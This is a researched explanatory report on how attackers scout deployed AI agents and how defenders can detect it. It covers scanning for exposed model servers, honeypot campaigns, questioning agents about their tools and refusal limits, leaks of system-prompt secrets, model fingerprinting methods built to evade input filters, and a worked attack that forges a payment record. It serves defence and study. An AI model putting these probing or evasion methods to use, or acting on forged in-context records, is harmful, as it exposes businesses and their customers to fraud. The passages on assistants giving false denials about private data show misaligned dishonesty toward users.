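# Detecting Reconnaissance Against Deployed AI Agents

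## What reconnaissance against an AI agent is

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model plans steps and acts through tools, usually with its own instructions and memory. Reconnaissance against an agent means gathering information about it to plan or aim a later attack. Computer security borrowed the term from the military, and as in military use, a defender who notices reconnaissance has some time to prepare. But much of the reconnaissance against agents consists of asking them questions, which customers also do all day, so it can be hard to distinguish from ordinary use.

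### The parts of an agent

A retailer, for example, might put a support agent on its website. When a shopper types a complaint into a chat window, the agent searches the retailer's help documents, looks up the order and issues a refund if the policy allows it. It also answers mail sent to the returns address.

The central component is a language model, which reads the conversation and produces the next reply or request to a tool. The retailer probably rents it from a provider that rents the same model to thousands of other businesses. The retailer's software begins every conversation with a set of instructions, often called the system prompt, which might include a rule such as "refund orders under £50 without asking a colleague". The memory holds notes from earlier conversations. The knowledge base holds the help documents, and a search step finds the relevant passages and adds them to what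 the model reads, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

Tools are the functions the agent can call. The retailer's agent has three: document search, order lookup and refund. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools offered by servers. An MCP server is designed to send a list of its tools, with descriptions, to a client that requests it. The last part is the hosting, meaning the servers, web addresses and accounts on which everything else runs. *Agentic Recon*, from Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells security for agents, notes that agents have supporting infrastructure like any other application, and that outsiders can find much of it.

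The retailer sets guardrails around these parts, which are controls that restrict what the agent accepts, says or does. A guardrail can be a line in the instructions, a filter that screens messages, or a hard limit inside the refund tool. The hard limit holds even when someone gets the model to ignore its instructions.

Each part holds something an attacker would like to know. An attacker who learns of the £50 rule can file many claims for £49 that never reach a human. If he learns which model the agent runs on, he can rent the same model and rehearse there, where the retailer has no record of it. *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems by the American non-profit MITRE, describes this method, in which adversaries look for weaknesses through a provider's public interface and then turn to applications built on the same model.

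### Passive reconnaissance and probing

MITRE also maintains ATT&CK, a wider catalogue of attacks on computer systems, which defines reconnaissance as "actively or passively gathering information that can be used to support targeting". Zenity Labs' *Mapping the AI Attack Surface Before You Touch It* defines it for agents as the systematic discovery, listing and mapping of publicly deployed agents and the infrastructure behind them, including their tools, knowledge, authentication and revealing metadata. This is a good inventory of what there is to learn, but it covers only public agents and doesn't specify a purpose, so a retailer listing its own agents would meet the definition. MITRE's definition includes an adversary, which matters a good deal for detection, as the hard cases below show.

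Passive reconnaissance is gathering information without sending anything to the target. An attacker might read a job advertisement that names the retailer's agent platform, look the company up in a registry of MCP servers, or search a database of internet scans that someone else carried out. Probing is sending requests to the target and studying the replies. MITRE counts it as active scanning when someone emails an organisation's service address and checks the reply for signs that an agent manages the inbox.

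The boundary between passive reconnaissance and probing is slightly blurred. Reading the retailer's help pages leaves lines in its web server's log, but they look like any shopper's, and the agent never receives a message. Guessing the web addresses where agents might run sends traffic to a hosting company, yet Zenity Labs discusses it among passive methods. A defender can usefully ask whether the activity leaves a record that the defender holds, and whether anything in that record differs from ordinary traffic. Passive reconnaissance usually leaves the defender no record, while probing leaves one that may look like ordinary traffic.

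The two kinds of reconnaissance tend to happen in sequence. Zenity Labs describes an attacker who first finds targets through indexes, registries and each platform's predictable patterns, then interacts with the agent directly to learn its tools, its embedded documents and the identities it acts under.

### Where the catalogues place it

In 2011 computer scientists at the American defence company Lockheed Martin described a network intrusion as a "kill chain" of seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objective. A defender who breaks the chain at any phase stops the attack. In the retailer's case, an attacker would find out about the refund tool and the £50 rule (reconnaissance), write a deceptive message (weaponization), and send it through the chat window (delivery). Exploitation would happen when the model acts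 on the message. The attacker could also put a false note in the agent's memory (installation), but may not need to, since a single conversation can be enough to get the money.

Critics of the kill chain objected that its early phases take place outside the defended network, where the defender can do little about them. This objection holds for passive reconnaissance against agents but applies less to probing, because the attacker must question the agent itself, through the same interface they will later use for the attack.

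ATT&CK, which MITRE first published in 2015, groups attackers' actions by purpose instead of placing them in a fixed sequence. MITRE calls each purpose a tactic and each way of achieving it a technique. Reconnaissance became a tactic in 2020. The current version, released in October 2026, has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for business systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

ATLAS applies the same scheme to AI systems. MITRE added a group of entries on agents in September 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists one for discovering an agent's configuration and separate entries for discovering its embedded knowledge, its tool definitions and the triggers that activate it. Version 2026.07 contains at least six entries directly about scouting an agent, each with a maturity label. "Feasible" means researchers have shown that the technique works, "demonstrated" means someone has made it work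 on a realistic system, and "realized" means attackers have used it in a real incident.

| ATLAS entry | What an attacker would learn about the retailer's agent | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Active Scanning | That the agent exists, where it answers, whether it reads the returns inbox | Realized |
| Gather RAG-Indexed Targets | Which documents it searches | Demonstrated |
| Discover AI Agent Configuration | Its data sources, its tools, and the events that start it | Demonstrated |
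| AI Agent Configuration | The same, from configuration files left in public, sometimes with credentials | Demonstrated |
| Discover LLM System Information | Its instructions, and the keywords and special characters the model responds to | Demonstrated |
| Discover AI Model Family | Which family of models it runs on | Feasible |

Under these labels, only general scanning is confirmed in real attacks, and the evidence for techniques specific to agents comes from demonstrations. This limits how confidently anyone can say how common those techniques are, but it is weak evidence that they are rare, because an incident is catalogued only after someone notices it, and a few questions to a chatbot are easy to overlook. The labels are also rough. In separate entries, MITRE rates discovering the system prompt as demonstrated and extracting it, which is nearly the same act, as only feasible.

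ATLAS awkwardly splits information-gathering between two tactics. Reconnaissance serves to "plan future operations", while Discovery is how an adversary learns about an environment, which MITRE associates with the period after a break-in. PromptRiskDB, an outside index of the catalogue, lists eight techniques under *Reconnaissance* and nine under *Discovery*. The entry on agent configuration belongs to Discovery and refers to agents "present on the victim's system". Yet one method it describes is to ask the agent, "What tools do you have access to?", and anyone on the internet can ask the retailer's agent that without breaking in first.

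The split made sense for networks, where an attacker usually had to get inside to learn what was there. A public agent already has access to the order database and the refund system, and it talks to strangers. A defender who watches only for what MITRE files under Reconnaissance would therefore miss the most informative questions an outsider can ask, so it makes more sense to treat both headings as one activity. There is little guidance on detecting it. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, still lists no artifacts for MITRE's *Discover AI Agent Configuration* entry.

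### What reconnaissance is not

Several other attacks pass through the same chat window, and some of them can serve reconnaissance.

Prompt injection uses text to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its owner's. The attacker may type the text into the chat or hide it in a document or email that the agent will read later. Prompt injection aims to change what the agent does, whereas reconnaissance aims to gather information. When an attacker uses an injection to make the agent disclose its system prompt, the injection is a method of reconnaissance.

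Jailbreaking gets a model to set aside its safety training or guardrails and produce what it would normally withhold. An attacker who is only finding out which requests the retailer's agent refuses is still doing reconnaissance. In practice an attacker alternates between the two, and MITRE notes that people refine jailbreak prompts by repeated trial until one succeeds, so a series of refusals in a log may come from either.

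In model theft, or extraction, an attacker sends a great many queries to a model and trains a copy on the replies. The goal is to obtain the model itself, but an attacker can also use a copy to practice attacks on the original. ATLAS has separate entries for copying a model to steal it and copying a model to prepare attacks, but they describe the same procedure in almost the same words, and a defender could not tell from the traffic which one was happening.

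In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker tries to exhaust the agent or run up its owner's bill and has no interest in the replies. Heavy automated probing can resemble this because of its volume, but careful probing does not.

The phrase "AI reconnaissance" can also cause confusion, because many writers use it for scouting carried out *by* AI. Huq and Sancho, in *From LinkedIn to Tailored Attack in 30 Minutes*, describe how off-the-shelf AI tools turn employees' public posts into profiles for targeted fraud. The October 2026 version of ATT&CK records an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. In both cases AI was the attacker's tool, and the targets were people or ordinary computer systems. Reconnaissance against an agent is defined by its target, so it includes cases where an attacker uses one agent to question another.

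### Four hard cases

A curious customer asks the retailer's agent what it can do, whether it can see her address, and how large a refund it can give. She may use the exact question in MITRE's entry. This is not reconnaissance, because she isn't planning an attack, but the log of her conversation could be identical to an attacker's, so defenders can't always infer intent from it.

The security researcher is harder to classify. *Interrogators* (2025), published by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, introduced an open-source program that maps an agent's tools from outside by questioning it in two stages with the help of a language model. The study tested the program on three versions of a deliberately vulnerable agent: a basic version, a version with email tools delivered through an MCP server, and a version with no tools, included to check for false findings. In the best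 case, the program found every tool in both versions that had any. The result is weak evidence about well-guarded commercial agents, because these were practice targets, but it shows that questioning an agent can reveal its tools without access to the source code. Running the program against one's own test agent is research. If the retailer hires someone to run it against the live agent, the definition again excludes it, because no attack will follow. The retailer would still want its alarms to go off, since silence would mean they could also miss a real attacker.

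Automated quality tests can also look like reconnaissance. Each night the retailer's own software might send the agent thousands of odd, repetitive questions, many of them chosen to find the point at which it refuses. Judged by behaviour alone, this is the most obvious probing in the log. Because the tests are harmless, operators usually exempt the test account from monitoring, which means anyone who gets hold of that account can probe the agent unmonitored.

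The definition includes an attacker who uses stolen credentials. He logs in as a real customer or employee, or uses a stolen API key, and starts to explore. In the kill chain he is already past reconnaissance, and MITRE would call his activity Discovery, but he is still gathering information to aim a later act. His valid login makes him harder to find because he passes every identity check.

Whether each of the four cases is reconnaissance depends on its purpose, which a monitor cannot observe. A monitor can establish that an activity would serve reconnaissance, but confirming that it is reconnaissance requires knowing who holds the account, whether anyone authorised a test, and what happened next.

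### Where a defender can look

Telemetry is the records a running system produces of requests, replies, tool calls, processes and network connections. The system's observability is how fully someone can reconstruct events from those records. For the retailer's agent, evidence of reconnaissance is in five places, and no kind of reconnaissance appears in all five.

- At the network edge, the retailer can record where requests come from, how often, and with what technical headers. Scans for open services appear here. The meaning of a question does not.
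- In the conversation, it can read the messages and the replies. This is where questions about tools, rules and refusals appear.
- Tool calls leave a record of which function the agent invoked, with what arguments, and whether the call succeeded. An order lookup for a nonexistent order, repeated with small variations, would stand out here more clearly than in the chat.
- The operating system can record which processes ran and which files they opened. That matters once someone reads a configuration file directly and has no need to ask.
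- Outside sources include search indexes, code repositories, MCP registries and scan databases. The retailer cannot see who consults them, but it can check what they reveal about its own agent. It can also learn from honeypots, fake systems that researchers set up to record whoever comes looking.

Software that searches these records for suspicious activity works in one of two ways. Signature detection compares activity with a list of known bad patterns, such as the characteristic requests of a particular scanning program. It is precise for listed patterns but misses anything else, which is a serious limitation when a question in plain language can be paraphrased in many ways. Anomaly detection builds a model of normal activity and flags departures from it. This can catch new techniques, but it also flags customers with unusual problems.

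Two numbers measure how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of real attacks that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Neither means much alone, because harmless cases vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that the retailer's agent holds 10,000 conversations a day and that 10 of them are probing. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would raise 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so roughly one alarm in twelve would be real. If the false positive rate were 0.1%, there would be only about 10 false alarms, and a small team could review all the alarms in a morning.

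## Finding exposed agents and their interfaces

An attacker has to find the retailer's agent before questioning it, and the chat window is only one place to look. If the retailer runs its own model, it may use Ollama, a free program for serving language models from one's own hardware. A gateway such as LiteLLM may sit between the agent and its models, forwarding requests to several model providers and holding the retailer's access keys for all of them. The refund and order tools may be behind an MCP server with its own web address. An outsider who reaches the gateway or the MCP server can bypass the agent and any guardrail that exists only in the agent's instructions.

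### Discovery without contact

Businesses often embed an agent's chat window in their own pages as a frame loaded from the agent platform's servers. The page's code then contains a link to the platform, which can be found with search engines that index links between sites. Zenity Labs found about 5,000 demonstration pages for agents built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's agent platform, through one such search. Host names can also expose agents. Copilot Studio puts an identifier for the customer's environment in the host name, where ordinary tools for listing subdomains can find it. Builders who use OpenAI's Agent Builder host their agents themselves, but many keep the default project name from OpenAI's sample code, and some hosting companies use that name in the web address.

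MCP servers are harder to find by guessing because they don't use a predictable port, the numbered channel on which a service listens. But they do appear in directories, such as the official MCP registry, which publishes a list that anyone can download and that includes some servers' addresses. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security study of MCP servers, combined eleven sources, including public logs of web certificates, software package registries and several MCP directories, and confirmed 640 servers in production use.

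Companies such as Shodan and Censys build device indexes by continually contacting addresses across the internet and recording the responses, which customers can then search. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026. Of these, 687 advertised control over the host system, such as the ability to run commands on it.

Counts of exposed Ollama servers vary with the method. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 21,100 hosts on a single day, dropped about half as probable honeypots, and kept 10,600. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, counted 175,108 hosts over 293 days, but more than a third of those appeared only once. About 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, a label that describes what the model supports and doesn't prove that anyone has connected a tool to it. Moving a server to an unusual port offers little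 protection, since over a quarter of the instances found in *Ollama Drama* were on non-default ports.

The retailer can't see searches of an index like Censys or Shodan, because they run on the index company's own servers. The retailer's logs may show a visit from the index's scanner, but that visit looks the same no matter how many people, if any, later look up the result. Searches of registries and link databases are hidden from the retailer in the same way. A server's owner gets a record only when someone contacts the listed server to check that it is real. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), researchers took candidates from Shodan and a similar index, FOFA, and then sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection, which its owner could have logged.

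### The GreyNoise campaigns

Most public evidence about active scanning comes from honeypots. In January 2026, GreyNoise, a security company that monitors scanning across the internet, reported that its honeypots imitating Ollama servers had recorded 91,403 sessions since October 2025. Two IP addresses accounted for 80,469 of them, all within eleven days from 28 December. Those sessions probed more than 73 model endpoints, covering every major model family, with requests in both OpenAI and Google formats. GreyNoise believes the scans were meant to find misconfigured proxies that would forward a stranger's requests to a commercial model at the owner's expense.

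The messages were harmless. The most common was "hi", which the honeypots received 32,716 times, followed by a question about the number of US states, which they received 27,778 times. Any sensible reply proves that a model is running and that it answers strangers. The reply can also help identify the model, because early models in particular had trouble with the question about states, as GreyNoise's Bob Rudis told IT Brew (2026).

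The other campaign was smaller and technically more aggressive. It used server-side request forgery, which makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses. If the request arrives, the attacker knows the server is vulnerable. The traffic came from 62 IP addresses in 27 countries and peaked over Christmas, with 1,688 sessions in 48 hours.

GreyNoise judged that the people behind this second campaign were "probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters", who earn rewards by reporting flaws. It attributed the enumeration campaign to a professional threat actor, even though those visitors said "hi" while the ones in the second campaign tried to trigger a vulnerability. GreyNoise based both judgments on information from outside the conversations. Researchers routinely use the callback service from the second campaign, whereas the two addresses in the enumeration campaign had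 a long record of trying to exploit other software, targeting more than 200 vulnerabilities. A retailer with only its own logs would have had neither fact, and even with both, the judgments are informed guesses.

### From scanning to resale

Didier Stevens, a volunteer incident handler for the SANS Institute, also found the question about US states in his honeypot logs, but interpreted it differently. In *How many states are there in the United States?*, Stevens (2026) took it for a search for open models, "not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them."

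*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes 35,000 sessions captured between December 2025 and January 2026 by honeypots that the security company Pillar ran. Cohen and Fogel reconstruct a supply chain in which scanners list exposed servers, a second set of machines tests whether the servers work and how good their answers are, and a marketplace called silver.inc sells access to more than 30 model providers at a discount of 40 to 60%. On average, the tests came two to eight hours after public scanning. Cohen and Fogel conclude that the attackers find their targets through Shodan and Censys, but concede that the operation might run its own scanners, which would fit the timing equally well.

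GreyNoise and Pillar seem to have observed the same operator. One of the two addresses in GreyNoise's enumeration campaign is in the range that Pillar recommends blocking, and a longer version of the report by Cohen and Fogel identifies it as the one that tested servers for silver.inc. The two reports are therefore not independent evidence of two operations. Together they explain the small-talk prompts better than either does alone, since a reseller needs to know which models answer and has no reason to break anything.

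Pillar also reported that by late January, reconnaissance against MCP servers made up 60% of the attack traffic it recorded. Cohen and Fogel attribute this to a separate actor and have found no confirmed link to silver.inc. By contrast, in an earlier experiment, GreyNoise put three kinds of MCP honeypot online in 2025, and scanners found every one within days but sent nothing designed for MCP. The two results can't be used to estimate a growth rate, because the companies used different honeypots and a single busy scanner can greatly inflate a percentage.

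The quiet that GreyNoise described didn't last. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that attackers exploited two flaws in the parts of LiteLLM that handle MCP. On honeypots that still had LiteLLM's default key, intruders also asked the model for its name. Wiz counts this question and the search for stored credentials as parts of the same reconnaissance, and explains that the answer helps intruders decide whether to steal the provider keys, use up the owner's quota or move on. Wiz published no session totals, so its report doesn't show how often these attacks happen.

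### Later measurements

Between 22 February and 3 June 2026, Zenity Labs' honeypots received about 60,000 requests from 235 addresses that only checked whether a server was alive. About 31,000 more requests, from about 1,000 addresses, read the list of available models. Two automated visitors sent much of the traffic. One sent "Hi" 2,619 times to each of eight models. The other sent about 23,000 requests to 31 models while trying 40 different access keys.

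Zenity Labs concedes that researchers use the same techniques, but argues that the volume suggests malice, and adds that security services had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses. Neither argument is strong, because a badly written research script can produce enormous volume and an address can be flagged just for scanning. The company's best evidence of purpose is a coding session that, according to its *Proof Over Prediction*, someone routed through one of its honeypots by mistake. The session exposed a scanner built to list LiteLLM servers across the internet, along with the scanner's results. Others were using the honeypots as free computing power, in one case to direct an automated attack agent at a French online shop.

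Two university teams have since published measurements. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) reports on a single server that ran for eight weeks as part of a University of Luxembourg project and received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses. Requests for the model list or the front page made up 64% of the total, and 71% of the addresses sent only one request. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) covers four Ollama honeypots that ran for 84 days, two on a university network in Denmark and two with a cloud company in Germany. They received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses, and 79% of the requests were only for information about the server or its models.

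The Danish total is twelve times the Luxembourg total, but the number of addresses is only a fifth higher. Most of the difference comes from addresses that kept sending requests. In the Danish study, a single address sent as many as 63,690 requests to one honeypot. Session and request counts are therefore a poor guide to how many people are looking.

The Danish data may also contain indirect evidence of passive discovery. Only 1,072 of the 2,793 addresses requested the server's front page, the obvious place to start for someone who doesn't know what the server is running. Elzer and colleagues suggest that whoever used the others may have already learned from an index such as Shodan that it was running Ollama, but they also allow for other explanations, such as attackers using different addresses for different steps.

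### Signals of scanning and how attackers can remove them

The campaigns stood out because of a few regularities in the traffic. One was the connection fingerprint, a short code computed from how a client program connects and arranges its requests. Two machines running the same tool with the same settings usually produce the same code, wherever they are.

| Signal | Where it exposed a campaign | Change that would remove it |
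|---|---|---|
| Source address | Two addresses made all 80,469 enumeration sessions at GreyNoise | Rent new addresses, or use each one only briefly |
| Connection fingerprint | One fingerprint appeared in 99% of the attacks in GreyNoise's callback campaign, across 62 addresses | Switch to other client software or alter its settings |
| Repeated question | GreyNoise and Stevens both found the question about US states | Generate a new wording for each request |
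| Many endpoints in succession | One visitor tried 31 models on a gateway run by Zenity Labs | Read the model list once, or slow down |
| Callback domain | GreyNoise found 580 domains of a well-known testing service | Register a private domain |

Each of these changes takes little effort, and some attackers already make them. Some of the callback probes that Zenity recorded against Ollama came through Tor, a network that hides a user's address, and another campaign against Zenity's honeypots rotated through more than 20 addresses. In the Danish study, 1,536 requests asked the model to spell a random string backwards, and 1,531 of them were unique because the string kept changing. A filter that looks for an exact sentence would miss nearly all of these. A filter that matches the template, like the patterns Elzer and colleagues used to sort their data, would catch them, but it would fail against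 an attacker who has a language model paraphrase the request.

Attackers can change one identifying feature of their requests more easily than all of them at once. Hammouchi and Lenzini captured 601 requests that carried a program for stealing cloud credentials. The first version came from a mobile network in Tunisia, and three days later an extended version arrived from two rented servers in Germany. An address filter would have treated the three sources as unrelated, but all three used the same unusual client name, and the code of the two versions was 93% similar. Hammouchi and Lenzini conclude only that the sources shared a tool, since separate people may well use the same one. Linking a careful attacker's requests when they are spread over many identities is harder and requires methods that combine weak evidence.

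How useful these signals are depends on where the retailer applies them. Zenity Labs advises treating "hi", "hello" and similar messages on chat endpoints as reconnaissance. That might work on a bare model server, but in the retailer's chat window it would flag a large share of customers, because people open conversations by saying hello. Only the retailer's own software should ever contact the model server, so a request from any other source should raise an alarm, whatever its wording. Requiring authentication would turn most of those requests into failed logins. The retailer can't apply this source check to the customer-facing agent, because that agent is meant to talk to strangers.

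### Limits of honeypot evidence

Honeypots can't establish how common scanning is across the internet. Hammouchi and Lenzini say that one server over a short period supports no claim about the wider population. A single honeypot can miss much of the activity. In the Danish study, about 65% of the addresses contacted only one of the four honeypots, and the busiest honeypot recorded only about half of all the addresses found. Attackers may also recognise honeypots and avoid them. Censys removed suspected honeypots by excluding any host that offered more than 45 services, and an attacker with access to the same index could do the same. The honeypots at both universities run no real model, so a visitor can identify them by setting a problem that needs reasoning, and then leave. All of this biases the records towards crude automated scanning, which is a reason not to conclude that careful reconnaissance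 is rare.

Honeypot data also provides little evidence about whether attackers succeed, because a honeypot contains nothing of value to take. None of the decoy credentials in the Luxembourg study were later seen in use. Evidence that exposure leads to real losses has to come from investigations of working systems. Microsoft (2026), for example, traced the compromise of a LiteLLM gateway, with high confidence, to a probable exploit of its exposed interface. That case shows that a scanner's list can be useful to an attacker, but it doesn't indicate what share of the listed servers attackers ever break into.

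The companies behind most of these figures, including GreyNoise, Pillar, Wiz, Zenity and Censys, sell products that protect against or detect exposure, so they have a commercial reason to make the threat look large. This affects their wording more than their data. GreyNoise and Pillar call the sessions they recorded "attack sessions". By contrast, Hammouchi and Lenzini found that a substantial share of their visitors were well-known research scanners, and Elzer and colleagues warn against classing all traffic to a public server as malicious. The university researchers' findings support the companies' description of the traffic, but the researchers are much more cautious about its purpose.

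For the retailer, the most important gap is that honeypots reveal almost nothing about attackers' interest in a particular firm. A SANS Internet Storm Center diary describes two weeks of logs from an ordinary web server, which recorded attempts to find MCP servers, configuration files for AI assistants and exposed model endpoints, although the server hosted none of these. A similar request in the retailer's logs would therefore be weak evidence that someone had singled it out. An attacker targeting the retailer would have little need to scan, because the agent's address is on the retailer's website. None of these studies describes a honeypot that imitates a named company's customer agent.

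## Learning an agent's abilities, limits and model

An attacker who has found the retailer's agent still has to learn what it can do, what it refuses and which model it runs on. The simplest way is to ask the agent. He can also work out the model from its replies, or watch the agent deal with other people and websites.

### Asking the agent

In June 2026 Akamai, a web infrastructure and security company that sells a firewall for AI applications, published a survey of what public assistants disclose to strangers. Its researchers asked plain questions of the chat assistants on more than 170 websites, all from Cisco's list of the 500,000 most popular domains. They used no deception or follow-up questions and did not try to extract system prompts. They tested only assistants from specialist vendors, reasoning that those that companies built themselves would probably be at least as exposed.

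| Subject of the question | Successes | What the successful replies contained |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant can do | 85% | Supported tasks, product areas, examples |
| Which requests it must refuse | 40% | Categories such as internal systems, unauthorised actions and legal advice |
| Whether it can search documents | 54% | All confirmed that it could |
| Whether other systems feed its knowledge base automatically | 56% | 37% of them claimed something of the kind |
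| Whether it has private or confidential data | 73% | None admitted to any |
| Whether it can act through tools | 45% | 24% of them admitted to tools |
| Which tools it has (smaller group) | 50% | Lists or descriptions of tools |

A "success" often meant only that the assistant answered the question. For the question about private data, 73% of the attempts succeeded, but every answer was a denial. For tools, 45% of the attempts succeeded and 24% of those answers were confirmations, so about 11% of all attempts confirmed that the assistant could act through other systems. The same calculation gives about 21% for automatic feeds. The success rate matches the confirmation rate only for document search, where every successful attempt produced a confirmation.

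An answer can also be false. Akamai's researchers manually examined some of the assistants and concluded that they must hold sensitive information to perform the tasks they had described, whatever they said when asked. Conversely, a language model can describe a tool it doesn't have, so the SANS study of an automated questioning program included an agent with no tools as a control. Akamai's survey had no such control and doesn't give the number of assistants behind each percentage.

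Akamai calls its results a lower bound because a determined attacker would ask more than one question and phrase them better. They are probably a lower bound on how much assistants will disclose. It is less certain that they are a lower bound on how much of the disclosure is true, because an attacker who presses harder may also get more made-up answers.

If the retailer keeps its conversation logs, it will have every question and answer in full, but a single question of this kind looks no different from the curious customer's.

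### Learning from refusals

Boundary calibration means finding out where an agent's refusals begin and then shaping later requests to avoid them. The assistants in Akamai's survey were less likely to disclose their limits than their abilities, but the 40% that did often listed whole categories of forbidden requests. Such a list helps an attacker predict which wording is likely to trigger a refusal, and it hints at what the agent could do if nobody had forbidden it. If the retailer's agent replies that it can't refund more than £50 without asking a colleague, it has disclosed a refund tool, a £50 threshold and a human approval step.

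The attacker can also find the threshold without asking about it, by filing claims for different amounts and noting which ones go through. This leaves a more distinctive record than a question does, because the log holds a series of requests that differ only in the amount. The series is harder to notice if he spreads it over several accounts.

An agent's refusals can reveal information about the secret it is protecting. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) includes transcripts in which a model with a secret in its instructions repeats a list of random strings but leaves one out, explaining that it overlaps with something confidential. This confirms that the missing string resembles the secret. DeepSeek's model gave no explanation, but it still refused when a fragment of the secret was present, so an attacker could learn the same thing from the refusal alone. Telling an agent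 not to explain its refusals therefore removes only part of the leak, and it leaves honest customers not knowing why they were refused.

### Whether the knowledge makes attacks work

Akamai argues that these scraps of information let an attacker write a request that fits one particular agent. Its July follow-up to the survey, *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026), gives a worked example of an attack on Varda, a fictional travel agent that searches for flights, takes payments and issues tickets through three MCP servers.

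The attacker wants a ticket without paying. By making borderline requests and asking about procedure, he learns that Varda will not confirm a booking unless the conversation contains a successful payment. He then learns the tools' names and required inputs. He makes a legitimate booking and asks Varda for the payment tool's output to see what a payment record looks like. He also learns that a flight offer expires soon after the search, so he must search and attack in one session. He uses this information to forge a payment record, which he places in the conversation. Varda treats the forgery as real and requests the ticket. The flight server issues the ticket because it never checks whether the payment exists.

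The example shows how an attacker could use each piece of information from reconnaissance, but it doesn't measure how much the reconnaissance helps. Amit gives no success rate and no comparison with an attacker who skipped it. The claim that generic attacks rarely work may well be true, but the article gives no figure to support it.

Amit recommends that the flight server check every transaction number against the payment database. With that check in place, the attacker could know all of Varda's rules and still not get a ticket. The information was valuable because the server lacked this check, which also limits what the example can prove. This is a reason for the retailer to put the £50 limit inside the refund tool before worrying about who knows it.

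Varda's owner would have much better evidence than the owners of the assistants in Akamai's survey, because few travellers ask to see the raw output of a payment tool. A booking whose transaction number appears nowhere in the payment records is an even better signal, because no honest customer could cause it by asking an odd question. However, that signal appears only once the theft is under way.

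### What customers are entitled to know

Many of the answers that Akamai counted as successes are ones a good assistant should give. A shopper who asks whether the agent can issue a refund or see her address needs a true answer. Akamai concedes that some of its questions may look like reasonable requests for transparency, and that not every reply about capabilities was sensitive. On this reading, the 85% figure mostly reflects assistants behaving as they should.

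The question about private data strengthens the objection. No assistant admitted to anything, which for a security team was the best result in the survey. Yet some of the denials were probably false, and a customer asking about her own data would presumably have received the same false answer. The denials also protect little, because an attacker can infer which data an assistant can access from the tasks it performs. For example, an assistant that can look up an order must have access to order data.

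The objection doesn't cover everything on Akamai's list, though. Customers have no use for the internal name of the refund tool, the format of its records or the outside systems that feed the knowledge base. The £50 threshold is less clear-cut. Telling customers about it is honest and saves them time, but it also invites claims for £49. Whether the retailer can safely publish it depends on what else limits small claims, such as a cap on refunds per account. A disclosure rate can't be used to decide this, because it counts harmless and harmful answers alike.

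### Identifying the model from its replies

Asking an agent to name its model is unreliable. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 current models to identify themselves, ten times each. Only 20 of the 250 replies (8%) gave the exact model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified itself as GPT-4o mini, another company's model, in all ten of its replies. Intruders who ask a server for its model's name, as some did on Wiz's honeypots, may therefore get the wrong answer.

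Fingerprinting is more reliable. It identifies a model from characteristic behaviour, and the usual procedure is as follows:

1. The attacker chooses probes, which are questions or tasks on which models tend to differ.
2. He puts them to models whose identity he knows and stores the replies as references.
3. He puts the same probes, or closely related ones, to the unknown agent.
4. A trained classifier or a similarity score picks the reference model that fits the agent's replies best.

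Most of the work goes into the references, and he can collect those from model providers without contacting the retailer.

LLMmap (2024), the best-known early example, sends eight fixed questions. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, report that it identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. But several of its questions resemble prompt injections, which a defender can look for. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, ran the eight questions through common input filters. A prompt-injection filter flagged three and a jailbreak filter flagged four. The researchers also paired each question with each of 18 assistants' roles, and a filter for irrelevant requests rejected 133 of the 144 combinations.

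AdaptPrint avoids the filters by asking about the agent's own work. A language model writes the opening question, which for the retailer might involve weighing several products against a shopper's needs. The attacker then compares the agent with each candidate model in three ways:

- He asks the candidate the same question and compares the two replies.
- He gives the candidate the first part of the agent's reply and compares its continuation with the part he held back.
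- He asks the agent a follow-up question about its reply, gives the candidate the same exchange, and compares the answers.

The comparison counts both similar meaning and shared sequences of words. Starting from the agent's own reply matters because the retailer's hidden instructions have already shaped it. A candidate model that continues the reply is therefore partly influenced by those instructions, even though the attacker has never seen them.

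AdaptPrint sends the agent only opening questions and follow-ups, so a run with three opening questions should need six messages. The injection and jailbreak filters flagged none of the 48 opening questions that Li and colleagues tested, and the relevance filter rejected 3 of 54. A retailer that relied on such filters would catch LLMmap but almost entirely miss AdaptPrint.

White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, disguise the questioning further by using a small language model that holds an ordinary conversation, for example about customer support, and never asks anything adversarial. A classifier then identifies the agent's underlying model from the punctuation, word choice and similar features of its replies. They want the questioning to go unnoticed because they intend the method partly for investigating scammers, but it would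 work equally well for a scammer.

They also trained a system to judge whether two conversations came from the same agent, meaning the same model under the same system prompt. It doesn't need any earlier conversations with that agent. With one pair of conversations it reached an AUC of 0.77, meaning that a pair from the same agent scored higher than a pair from different agents 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 50 conversations per agent, the AUC rose to 0.94. On five public airline assistants it was 0.927, even with the airlines' names removed. However, assistants from five companies probably differ in more ways than two versions of one prompt. An attacker could use such a system to notice when the retailer has changed its agent's instructions, and then test the agent's limits again.

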